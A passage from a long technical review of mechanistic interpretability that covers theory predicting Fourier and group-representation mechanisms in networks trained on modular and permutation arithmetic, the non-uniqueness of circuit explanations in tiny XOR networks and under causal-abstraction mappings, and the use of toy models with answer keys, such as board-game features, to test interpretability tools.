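Every answer key for a naturally trained network has so far come from analyzing the network after training, so it includes any mistakes in that analysis. If researchers could predict the mechanism from the task alone, their answer key wouldn't depend on such an analysis, and they could test it by training a network. Most attempts concern modular addition and group multiplication, whose symmetries are simple enough to support proofs.

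Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, note that there are many valid ways to work out the time five hours after 9 am, such as counting up an hour at a time or picturing the hour hand turning. A theory has to explain why trained networks so often use a method similar to turning the hand.

### Networks with the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derive the waves from a general tendency of training. They define a network's margin as the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Larger weights widen every gap, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. According to an earlier theorem, when training penalises large weights, the networks with the lowest possible loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty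 shrinks toward zero.

To find the largest margin, the team used the fact that a network's smallest gap can't exceed its average gap. They worked out which neurons add most to the average gap for their size, and found that each of these neurons has weights with only one frequency. They then combined such neurons to make all the gaps equal. The smallest gap then equals the average, so no network with weights of the same size can have a larger margin.

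The theorem covers networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, where *p* is the modulus. In every such network with the largest margin, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The earlier example of addition modulo 7 shows why using every frequency helps. With all three frequencies at equal strength, the right answer beats every wrong one by 3.5, or 1.17 per frequency. Without frequency 3, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.40, a gap of 1.60, or 0.80 per frequency.

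The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer and no biases, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each input is a one-hot vector, and the training data include every pair. The penalty uses the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the square. Scaling a neuron's weights therefore multiplies its output and its penalty by the same amount, so dividing the same output among more neurons doesn't increase the total penalty. Under ordinary weight decay it would, which favours using fewer neurons.

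The prediction that each neuron has one frequency also holds in some networks that don't meet these assumptions. Morwani and colleagues observed it in a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty, and most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer also fit it. The prediction that the network uses every frequency is less reliable. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 512 neurons, more than the 448 the theorem requires, but uses only five of the 56 available frequencies.

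Networks closer to the theory's assumptions do use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a ReLU network with 512 neurons and one-hot inputs used all 11 frequencies for modulus 23. McCracken and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding also used all 29 frequencies for modulus 59, which had made them seem like exceptions. So the theory fits these networks, but it doesn't explain why adding a learned embedding reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

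Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups with real representations, such as the permutation groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the modular addition result to sums of *k* numbers, for networks with at least 2^(2*k* − 2) × (*p* − 1) neurons. This minimum is 16 times as large for four numbers as for two.

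The waves may depend more on the task than on the details of neural networks. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar and Beaglehole (2025) found that a method without neural networks or gradient descent also groks modular arithmetic. They present theoretical evidence that it adds with waves too.

### A destination computed from the multiplication table

S5 has seven irreducible representations, so knowing that a network will use some of them still leaves many possibilities. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (December 2026) narrows the choice using only the multiplication table.

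The network receives each permutation as a one-hot vector. These vectors span a space of 120 dimensions, which the seven representations divide into separate parts. A representation with *d* × *d* matrices has a part with *d*² dimensions, so the parts have 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36. The matrix that projects onto one of them has this entry for permutations *x* and *y*:

(*d*/120) × trace of ρ(*xy*⁻¹)

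The traces follow from the multiplication table, so anyone can calculate the projection before training.

These parts are special because of a symmetry in the task. If we rename every first input *x* as *gx* and every second input *y* as *yh*, where *g* and *h* are fixed permutations, the answer *xy* becomes *gxyh* and the task is otherwise the same. The team proves that the only subspaces that respect this symmetry are whole parts and combinations of them.

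The task also requires the network to distinguish all 120 permutations, which rules out using only the trivial and sign representations. The network must keep every dimension of any representation it uses. If it kept only two of the standard representation's four dimensions when combining the inputs, the trace for the correct answer would fall from 4 to 2.

The team calls a combination that meets both requirements a target subspace. The two smallest each have 16 of the 120 dimensions. One is for the standard representation and the other is for its sign-twisted version.

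The experiments used a network with 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs, trained on 40% of the table. Twenty ordinary runs fit their training data within 400 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. When the team confined the embeddings and output weights to the standard representation's subspace, the median fell to 150 steps, and the networks generalised before they had fit all their training data.

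Confining the network gives it part of the solution, so some speed-up is unsurprising. The useful comparison is with other subspaces.

| Subspace available to the network | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Median steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120 | 100% | 100% | 64,050 |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% | 150 |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% | Never |
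| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% | Never |
| Five coset indicators | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | Never |
| Coset indicators with the missing dimensions added | 17 | 100% | 100% | 150 |

Accuracy is low with five coset indicators because they can't distinguish the 24 permutations within each coset. Neurons in real networks use several sets of cosets, so the low accuracy isn't evidence against the coset explanation.

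The subspace calculated from theory did better than the 16 main directions taken from a trained network's weights, even though that network had solved the task.

### The effect of starting closer

The team also rotated the initial embeddings towards the target subspace by different amounts. They define alignment as the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace. A random embedding has an alignment of about 0.133, or 16/120. The delay became shorter as the alignment increased, and it closely followed this curve:

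steps to generalise = 447 + 107 × alignment^(−3.163)

The team fitted the curve only to the rotated runs. For an ordinary random start, it predicts 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the actual median. The prediction is impressive, but the team assumed the rule for how alignment grows rather than deriving it from the training procedure. The exponent also ranged from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and training sets.

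There is good evidence that alignment helps cause generalisation and is not just a side effect of whatever ends the delay. To test this, the team paused 20 ordinary runs after 5,000 steps and rotated their embeddings. Rotating towards the target subspace made the runs generalise 2.40 times sooner (the median), while rotating by the same angle towards a random subspace made them generalise only 1.10 times sooner.

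### Removing the subspace

The theory also gives an accuracy limit for networks with no target subspace available. If only the trivial and sign representations remain, the network can distinguish even permutations from odd ones, but nothing else. If both inputs are odd, for example, their product is even, but all 60 even permutations are equally likely, so the best guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right.

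In the experiment, each of the ten runs got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. This is 1.7%, slightly more than 1/60 because the answers in the test set are not perfectly balanced. Across 163 experiments with 17 groups and four tasks, no network exceeded the limit for its test set.

These results confirm the calculation, but they were almost certain in advance, because training can't recover information that never reaches the network. The team acknowledges that the results test the accuracy limit, not the claim that an ordinary network searches for the target subspace.

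Ordinary runs provide a better test of that claim. At the end of training, the median fraction of the embedding in the standard representation's subspace was 0.905. But in eight of the 20 runs the fraction was between 0.33 and 0.57, and these networks also generalised fully. They might fit one of the larger target subspaces, but the smallest one would be incomplete as ground truth for them.

All 20 runs favoured the standard representation over the sign-twisted one, although the two are equally good according to the theory. The team could reverse this result by changing the initialization. Three of ten runs switched with an initial alignment of 0.15 to the sign-twisted subspace, and all five runs switched with an alignment of 0.18. The team doesn't know why runs favour the standard representation by default. One possible reason, based on the ρ-set account, is that a complete circuit for the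 standard representation needs far fewer neurons.

A target subspace also doesn't specify how the neurons multiply, so the calculation predicts what the embeddings represent but not the whole mechanism.

It gives even less information about modular addition. When the modulus is prime, any single frequency distinguishes all the numbers. For modulus 113, this leaves 56 equally good two-dimensional subspaces, and real networks use several of them at once.

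### How a frequency wins

Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the team analyses how one of them takes over. The phases are random at the start, so each frequency has some mismatch *D* between its output phase and twice its input phase, which are equal in a finished network. Write α for a frequency's size in the input weights and β for its size in the output weights. Early in training, they change at these rates:

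rate of change of α ≈ 2*p* × α × β × cos *D*

rate of change of β ≈ *p* × α² × cos *D*

Suppose two frequencies start at the same size, one with no mismatch and the other with a mismatch of 60°. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so the mismatched frequency initially grows half as fast. Growth speeds up as α and β increase, which turns a small lead into a large one. Training gradually reduces the mismatch, but by then another frequency may be far ahead.

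The team calls this a lottery, because a frequency's starting size and mismatch determine its chance of winning. A separate lottery takes place in each neuron, which helps explain how a wide network can end up with every frequency.

The analysis is also linked to margins. While the weights are small, reducing the loss is almost the same as increasing the average gap between the right answer's logit and the mean of all the logits. Morwani and colleagues' proof also starts with an average gap, so the same waves have an advantage early in training.

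The equations apply to neurons that square their inputs, start with very small weights and train on the full table. Under these conditions, someone could in principle read the winning frequency from the first checkpoint, but that prediction would be based on the starting weights rather than the task. The proof also treats neurons as independent, whereas neurons in a network with a learned embedding share their input vectors, so it doesn't establish which five frequencies a transformer will use.

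### Longer sequences and different encodings

The way the inputs are encoded can affect the result too. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that multiply a sequence of *k* group elements. They prove that a simplified network with one hidden layer learns one irreducible representation at a time. For a real representation with *d* × *d* matrices, the order depends on this score:

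(strength of the representation in the encoding)^(*k* + 1) / *d*^((*k* − 1)/2)

The network next learns the representation with the highest score. In a one-hot encoding, every representation has a strength of 1, so those with smaller matrices score higher. When the network multiplies two permutations from S5, the sign representation scores 1, the two with 4 × 4 matrices score 0.5, and the one with 6 × 6 matrices scores 0.41. A 4 × 4 representation scores 1.22 times as high as the 6 × 6 one with two permutations, and 2.25 times as high with five.

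*Grokking as a Subspace Search* found a similar order in ReLU networks. After 10,000 steps, the sign representation made up 96% of the part of the logits that irreducible representations could explain, although it can't solve the task. The standard representation overtook it only near the end of the delay.

The score does not determine every choice. The two 4 × 4 representations have the same score when the inputs are one-hot, as do all the frequencies in addition modulo a prime. The theorem assumes an encoding without such ties, very small initial weights, and neurons that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU. A trainer who chooses an encoding with unequal strengths can use the theorem to predict the order.

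Architecture matters more as sequences get longer. A network with one hidden layer has to combine all the elements at once, so the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the length. Marchetti and colleagues construct two more efficient alternatives. A recurrent network can multiply eight elements one after another in seven steps, while a deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs and finish in three layers. All three networks use irreducible representations but produce different intermediate results. The constructions don't prove that training finds such networks, though trained recurrent networks showed some of the expected structure.

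### How the learning rule changes the number of neurons

Even with the task and architecture fixed, training can spread a computation over more or fewer neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows this for addition modulo 31 in networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

The team counted the neurons in use from the length of each neuron's outgoing weight vector, since a neuron with tiny outgoing weights hardly affects the output. The effective number of neurons is the square of the sum of these lengths, divided by the sum of their squares. With four neurons, the result is 4 if all the lengths are 1, and 2 if two lengths are 1 and the others are 0.

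Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser gave about 154 effective neurons in the first hidden layer. The number rose to about 254 when the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights was rescaled to the same size, without changing its direction. The networks used the same general Fourier method, although test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The explanation is that, in ordinary training, some neurons receive such small gradients that weight decay dominates and shrinks them. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay without changing the gradients had almost the same effect as equalising the gradients, which supports this explanation.

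The effective share of neurons rose from 60% to 99% when measured by weight length. It rose from 42% to 80% when the team instead removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in the right answer's logit. The computation spreads out by both measures, but the claim that nearly all the neurons contribute equally holds only for weight length.

Circuit size can depend on the training method as well as the task. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the team pruned as many neurons as possible while keeping 95% test accuracy. Between 33 and 98 neurons remained after ordinary training, and between 138 and 229 after training with equal gradients. An interpretability tool could therefore be correct in finding 50 neurons in a network trained the first way and 200 in one trained the second way.

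The learning rule can also prevent the mechanism from forming. Feedback alignment, which sends learning signals backwards through fixed random weights, fit the training data, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The same happened with a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Predictions based on the task therefore apply only if training reaches a solution that generalizes.

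### Multiplication modulo a prime

Modular multiplication tests whether the theory applies to a different task. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it seemed to use all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen shows that a pattern appears once the numbers are in the right order.

When the modulus is prime, the nonzero numbers form a group under multiplication, and all of them are powers of a single number. Modulo 7, that number can be 3:

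| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. Exponents repeat every six steps, so 7 is equivalent to 1, which is the exponent of 3, and the answer is 3. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with different labels, so a network should learn waves in the exponents.

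Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues. Its embeddings had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) when the numbers were ordered by their exponents, but none in numerical order. With the numbers ordered by exponent, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at one frequency, compared with none in numerical order.

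The finding that networks used every frequency therefore came from looking at the numbers in the wrong order. This mistake resembles the one about disc colours in OthelloGPT, but here group theory could have identified the right variable before training.

The four frequencies also partly fit the theory of target subspaces. There are 112 exponents, and a frequency distinguishes them all only if it shares no factor with 112. Of the four, only 47 does this. Frequency 56 only separates even exponents from odd ones, much as the sign representation separates even and odd permutations. Together the four can distinguish every exponent, but they are not the smallest set that can, since 47 is enough by itself.

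Nguyen found similar patterns in the weights and activations for ten primes, and in about 80% of random initializations for modulus 113, though the frequencies varied between runs. These patterns show that the network uses waves in the exponents, but not whether it combines them with the clock or the pizza algorithm, despite the name "discrete-log clock".

### Multiplication modulo a composite number

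When the modulus is composite, the nonzero numbers don't form a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. The trace in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation requires an inverse for every candidate answer, but numbers that share a factor with the modulus don't have one.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* proposes that networks use smaller groups instead. In multiplication modulo 15, for example, one such group is 3, 6, 9 and 12, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 serves as a local identity. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which equals 6 modulo 15. On this account, the network works out which group the product belongs to, then uses waves and local inverses to choose an answer within it.

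The team tested the idea on a transformer that multiplies modulo 165, where there are eight such sets. For the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, eight of the 79 possible frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the variation in the embeddings. One attention head's weights also changed at the boundaries between sets, as expected if the head helps choose the set.

The predicted formulas explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the logits, depending on the set. The fit was best for a set of only two numbers, where a high score is less impressive, and worst for the largest set, where a good fit would be most informative. Each fit compares only the answers within the correct set, so it doesn't test how the network chooses the set. The team did not run any ablations and describes its evidence as correlational.

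The proposal also requires a modulus that isn't divisible by the square of a prime. Modulo 12, for example, 6 is the only number whose greatest common divisor with 12 is 6, but 6 × 6 is 0, so 6 can't form a group by itself under multiplication. There is no prediction yet for such moduli.

### What the task fixes

These results show which parts of a mechanism researchers can derive from the task and which depend on the network's design and training.

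| Part of the mechanism | What it mainly depends on | What is known before training |
|---|---|---|
| Waves or irreducible representations | The task, provided the network generalises | The possible building blocks |
| Which of them the network uses | Starting weights, input encoding and whether the embedding is learned | A list of candidates, sometimes with an order |
| How the inputs combine, as in a clock or a pizza | The architecture, especially attention | A tendency |
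| How many neurons take part | The learning rule and the width of the network | A rough estimate from similar runs |

Theory is most useful for the first row. An analyst can use it to work out which variables to look for, and it would have prevented the mistake about modular multiplication. It can't yet replace examining individual checkpoints, because it leaves the other three rows partly unresolved.

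## Does a trained network have one correct explanation?

Examining a checkpoint yields an answer key only if it leads to a single explanation. Two networks trained on the same task may work differently, as clock and pizza networks do, but this only means that each checkpoint needs its own ground truth. A more serious problem arises if one checkpoint has several explanations that contradict each other and all pass the usual tests, because a tool could then disagree with the key without being wrong.

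Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply the term to explanations. An explanation is identifiable under a given set of tests if it is the only one that passes them. Two explanations are incompatible if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but differ on the algorithm or on where the network carries it out. An outline of a network and a detailed account of it can therefore both be correct.

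### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations by computer. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team used two methods to search for explanations made of logic gates.

They started from the network, running every sub-network with everything else deleted and keeping those that still computed XOR. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. They chose a threshold, counted activity above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked whether some gate produced those values from the values of the preceding neurons.

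Researchers started from the algorithm, writing down formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which swap activity between two runs.

| What the team counted | Number found |
|---|---|
| Sub-networks that compute XOR alone | 85 |
| Gate readings per sub-network, on average | 535.8 |
| Gate readings in total | 45,543 |
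| Placements of two candidate formulas with a perfect intervention score | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect placements, and the team tried only two. So neither search gave a unique algorithm or a unique location.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one gate reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These counts are underestimates because the team could not search the larger networks completely.

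Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not beyond about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of working sub-networks from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that computed a gate by chance also had several explanations. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks.

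### What the readings disagree about

An appendix describes a second XOR network of the same size, with 59 working sub-networks and 114,230 readings. One of these sub-networks has only 24 readings, few enough to compare by hand. Call its two neurons in the first hidden layer P and Q. The published thresholds show that P's activity has three levels:

| Inputs | Activity of P | Value with threshold −0.003 | Value with threshold 0.321 |
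|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

P computes "not both" with the lower threshold and "neither" with the higher one. Q has the same three-level pattern. In 12 of the readings, P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", and the reverse holds in the other 12.

Much of the variety among the 24 comes from how the search worked. They contain only six choices of thresholds, each appearing four times because some gates never receive certain combinations of values. For example, "neither" can't be true while "not both" is false, so we can't learn from ordinary inputs what the next gate would do with that combination. There are six choices partly because the search allowed only two-valued variables. If P and Q could have three values, one description would cover all six: each neuron tracks how many inputs are 1.

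But some of the disagreement is about how the network works. Two of the readings use the same formula, in which the output is 1 if "not both" is true and "neither" is false. They differ only in which neuron supplies which value. Suppose the sub-network runs on the inputs 1 and 0, and someone replaces P's activity with its activity for the inputs 1 and 1. The output should change to 0 if P supplies "not both", which is false for 1 and 1, but stay at 1 if P supplies "neither", which is false for both pairs of inputs.

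The sub-network can output only one of these answers, so at least one reading is wrong. Méloux and colleagues checked the gate readings only on ordinary inputs, which can't distinguish between the two, so their totals include explanations that a single intervention would rule out.

The search that started from formulas did use interventions. On this second network, four of 56 formulas had placements that the team lists as valid. Two of the four match the other two except that 0 and 1 are swapped in the intermediate values, so only two are distinct. These two can't both meet the paper's definition of a perfect score. Each has a placement that puts "A or B" at the third neuron in the first layer. If someone copies that neuron's activity from a run on inputs 1 and 0 into a run on inputs 0 and 0, one formula predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0. The count of valid placements therefore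 needs rechecking, though the counts of sub-networks and gate readings don't depend on it.

The totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are, but some of the 24 readings really do conflict, and those readings cover only one of the 59 sub-networks.

### Different circuits with the same function

The 59 sub-networks may not all be different mechanisms. A sub-network that works when the rest of the network is removed isn't necessarily the part the full network relies on, and several overlapping sub-networks may implement the same mechanism.

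*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the input. Running a circuit-finding program three times for each model and word-frequency group, from rare to common, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different word-frequency bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found only for one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the program returns one circuit from a family of interchangeable ones.

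The team showed that their tests can detect real differences by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests distinguished the circuits. In the language models, the tests could have missed accuracy differences below about one to three percentage points, as well as differences inside a single component. Within those limits, the result suggests that requiring a unique answer is too strict for an explanation as detailed as a list of connections.

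### Mappings that do the network's work

In the XOR study, each variable of an algorithm sits in particular neurons. Researchers often drop this restriction, because a network may spread a variable over many neurons. They apply a reversible mapping to a layer's activity, swap some of the new coordinates between two runs, and map the result back. They can train the mapping until the swaps have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts.

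*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, if there is no limit on the mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's intermediate values. The proof assumes that each layer's activity identifies the input exactly and that, for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then compute the algorithm's intermediate values from the input. When one of those values is swapped, the mapping can set the layer's activity to a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply information about the input and a way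 to produce outputs.

Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that computers can find such mappings. In one task, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With the most flexible mappings, swaps gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights. On the indirect object task, which is to complete "gave it to" with the right name, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in untrained language models. They could also fit the algorithm to two small trained models that can't do the task.

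The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The fitted mapping failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the fitting data. One of the three algorithms for the equality task stayed at about 50% even with flexible mappings, which the team attributes to the mappings being too small.

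### Restricting the mappings

An obvious response is to forbid mappings that are powerful enough to run the algorithm themselves. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago, because almost any object can count as running almost any program if we allow any mapping from physical states to computational states. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program's parts do.

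Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this reply for neural networks. They require interventions on the network and on the program to have matching effects, then ask which mappings between the two to allow. Their example is a circuit that checks whether each of two pairs of bits match, then compares the results. It can be translated into a circuit that checks the first pair, computes the final answer from all four bits, and copies that answer to the output. The second intermediate variable then represents the final answer instead of whether the second pair matches. The translation loses no information, so choosing between the two circuits depends on which variables one is willing to accept. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions like this are best studied through generalisation and prediction.

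Researchers usually restrict the mapping to a linear one, which can rotate or stretch the space of activity but not compute new nonlinear functions of it. Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. In a model with 410 million parameters, scores from linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. However, linear mappings can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly.

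They can also find variables that the network doesn't use, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how. A layer may contain one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output, even though the network doesn't normally connect them. A linear mapping can combine the two into a new coordinate, and swapping that coordinate then seems to show that the property controls the output.

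To demonstrate this, the team invented a rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Competent English speakers don't follow this rule, and a language model shouldn't either, but a linear mapping made one appear to follow it.

Their second example is a variable that people had seriously proposed. In two-digit addition, a model might represent whether the units digits add up to ten or more, which requires carrying a 1. Rotations alone had not located this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that solves 99.1% of the problems. Sutter and colleagues added a linear step in two dimensions, and swaps then changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed those two dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model hardly needed them, since other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.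 They also prove that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

### Asking for more evidence or a shorter explanation

The carry example also shows the value of combining tests, because the supposed variable passed the swaps but removing it made little difference. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions instead of a single score, and Méloux and colleagues consider it promising to combine several criteria. A compact proof can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. Each further test can rule out explanations that passed the others, but it takes more work and may still leave more than one. Researchers also need a way to decide between explanations when tests disagree.

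*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives more specific advice on which tests to add. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The equivalent precaution for neural networks is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Any explanation that also appears in the random network needs another justification.

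The paper also distinguishes two reasons a network can have more than one explanation. Sometimes the observations are too limited to choose between explanations, and restricting the permitted explanations helps. At other times, the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find out how they interact. The two readings of P and Q are an example of limited observations, and one swap would supply the missing evidence.

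Running more tests also means making more choices about the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and measures how much the evidence changes. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, for example that a circuit includes every relevant pathway or that replacing activity doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. Disclosure lets evaluators see which tests could still overturn an explanation, though it doesn't make the explanation unique.

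Preferring shorter explanations takes less work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this preference, minimality, among the remedies for limited observations. It rules out explanations with needless complications, such as gates that behave differently only on combinations that never occur. But it doesn't help with the two opposing readings of P and Q, which have the same formula and the same number of neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks either, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it has one more component. The shortest explanation may also be false, because training doesn't necessarily produce the shortest method.

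### Choosing a level of detail

Some explanations only seem to compete. In networks trained on S5, individual neurons can be described in terms of either cosets or representations, and the disagreement was over which described the whole method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the level of detail part of the definition of an explanation. It defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

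Sun and Toneva tested a way of detecting equivalence by comparing networks' internal activity. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count the numbers. They made 100 networks for each program, then measured how hard it was to tell networks for different programs apart, with higher scores for more similar groups. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method thus detected that the sorting programs differ, but also that they resemble each other more than they resemble the counting programs.

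Under this approach, a coarse description and a fine one can both be true. But the less a description specifies, the more networks it fits. A complete list of weights fits only one network, while "it computes XOR" fits every network that does so and identifies only the task. Researchers have to choose a level of detail in between, and explanations at the same level can still disagree. Méloux and colleagues kept the level fixed so that they would be counting competing explanations.

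### Settling for correct predictions

Another option is to stop looking for a single true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron had a certain value. Anyone who offers an explanation must specify the questions, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. If two explanations work equally well for all the questions, there is no need to choose between them.

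Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024 to defend a method for finding mappings. Critics had objected that the method's swaps could work by activating pathways that are normally dormant. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group replied in part that people could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the network.

This makes explanations easier to test, but it means giving up the claim that the network ordinarily works as described. The result also depends heavily on which questions are asked. The carry variable in Llama passes if the questions cover only swaps, but it looks much less important if they also cover removing it.

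### Four definitions of ground truth

These replies lead to different ideas of what an answer key should contain. The sub-network with neurons P and Q is small enough to try each idea on.

| Definition of ground truth | What the key would contain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | P supplies "not both" and Q supplies "neither" | Nothing in the original tests favours this over the reverse |
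| A set of equivalent descriptions | Every reading that counts as the same | Someone must define "the same" |
| A description at a stated level of detail | P and Q each track how many inputs are 1 | It omits how the network combines them |
| A table of intervention results | The output for every combination of P and Q | It lists facts without explaining them |

An answer key that lists only one algorithm would be arbitrary here, because using it would mean rejecting 23 of the 24 interpretations even though all 24 passed the same tests. Such a key suits compiled models better, because their makers know which program they compiled. Even then, a tool might describe the model just as accurately in other terms.

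If the key is a set of equivalent descriptions, its contents depend on the standard of equivalence. If readings need only give the same final outputs on ordinary inputs, all 24 are correct and the key contains no more than the task truth. If they must also give the same value for every neuron on ordinary inputs, the 24 readings form six groups. If they must give the same output after every swap, rewordings of a formula are equivalent, but the two opposing readings of P and Q are not.

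The description at a stated level is the easiest answer key to defend, because the published thresholds already support it. If one tool finds "not both" at P and another finds "neither", each has found part of the same three-level pattern. But this key can't be used to grade a claim about what the second layer does with the two counts.

The table of intervention results is the only definition that guarantees a unique answer, because the weights are fixed and each intervention has one result. There are four possible pairs of inputs, and P and Q can each take their activity from any of the four runs, which gives 16 combinations. Four occur in ordinary runs and 12 require a swap. The two opposing readings predict different outputs for ten of those 12, so the table would quickly show whether either is right. Both would be wrong if, with Q's activity taken from a run on 1 and 0, the output stayed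 at 1 whether P's came from a run on two 0s or on two 1s.

A table works best with a description. The description explains what the neurons represent, and the table determines which other descriptions should get the same mark. For P and Q, a key could include the 16 outputs and a statement that both neurons track the number of 1s. It would still not cover interventions outside the table, such as setting P to a value that no input produces.

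Such a table soon becomes too large to fill in. A network that adds modulo 113 allows millions of swaps at a single place, and far more at combinations of places. A key for that network can include only a sample of the results, or a proof that covers many of them at once.

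## How can these models be used to test interpretability tools?

Evaluators already use small models to score the features a tool finds, the circuits it proposes and the explanations it writes. Most of these tests compare the tool's output with a list of known facts, a planted circuit or a published explanation. Few use an answer key as detailed as a description combined with a table of interventions.

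### Scoring features against a game board

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each vector of another network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction is a candidate feature. Nobody has a list of the features an autoencoder should find in a language model, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on OthelloGPT and more than 500 on a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

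Their answer key is a list of yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. For chess, the team also added strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned.

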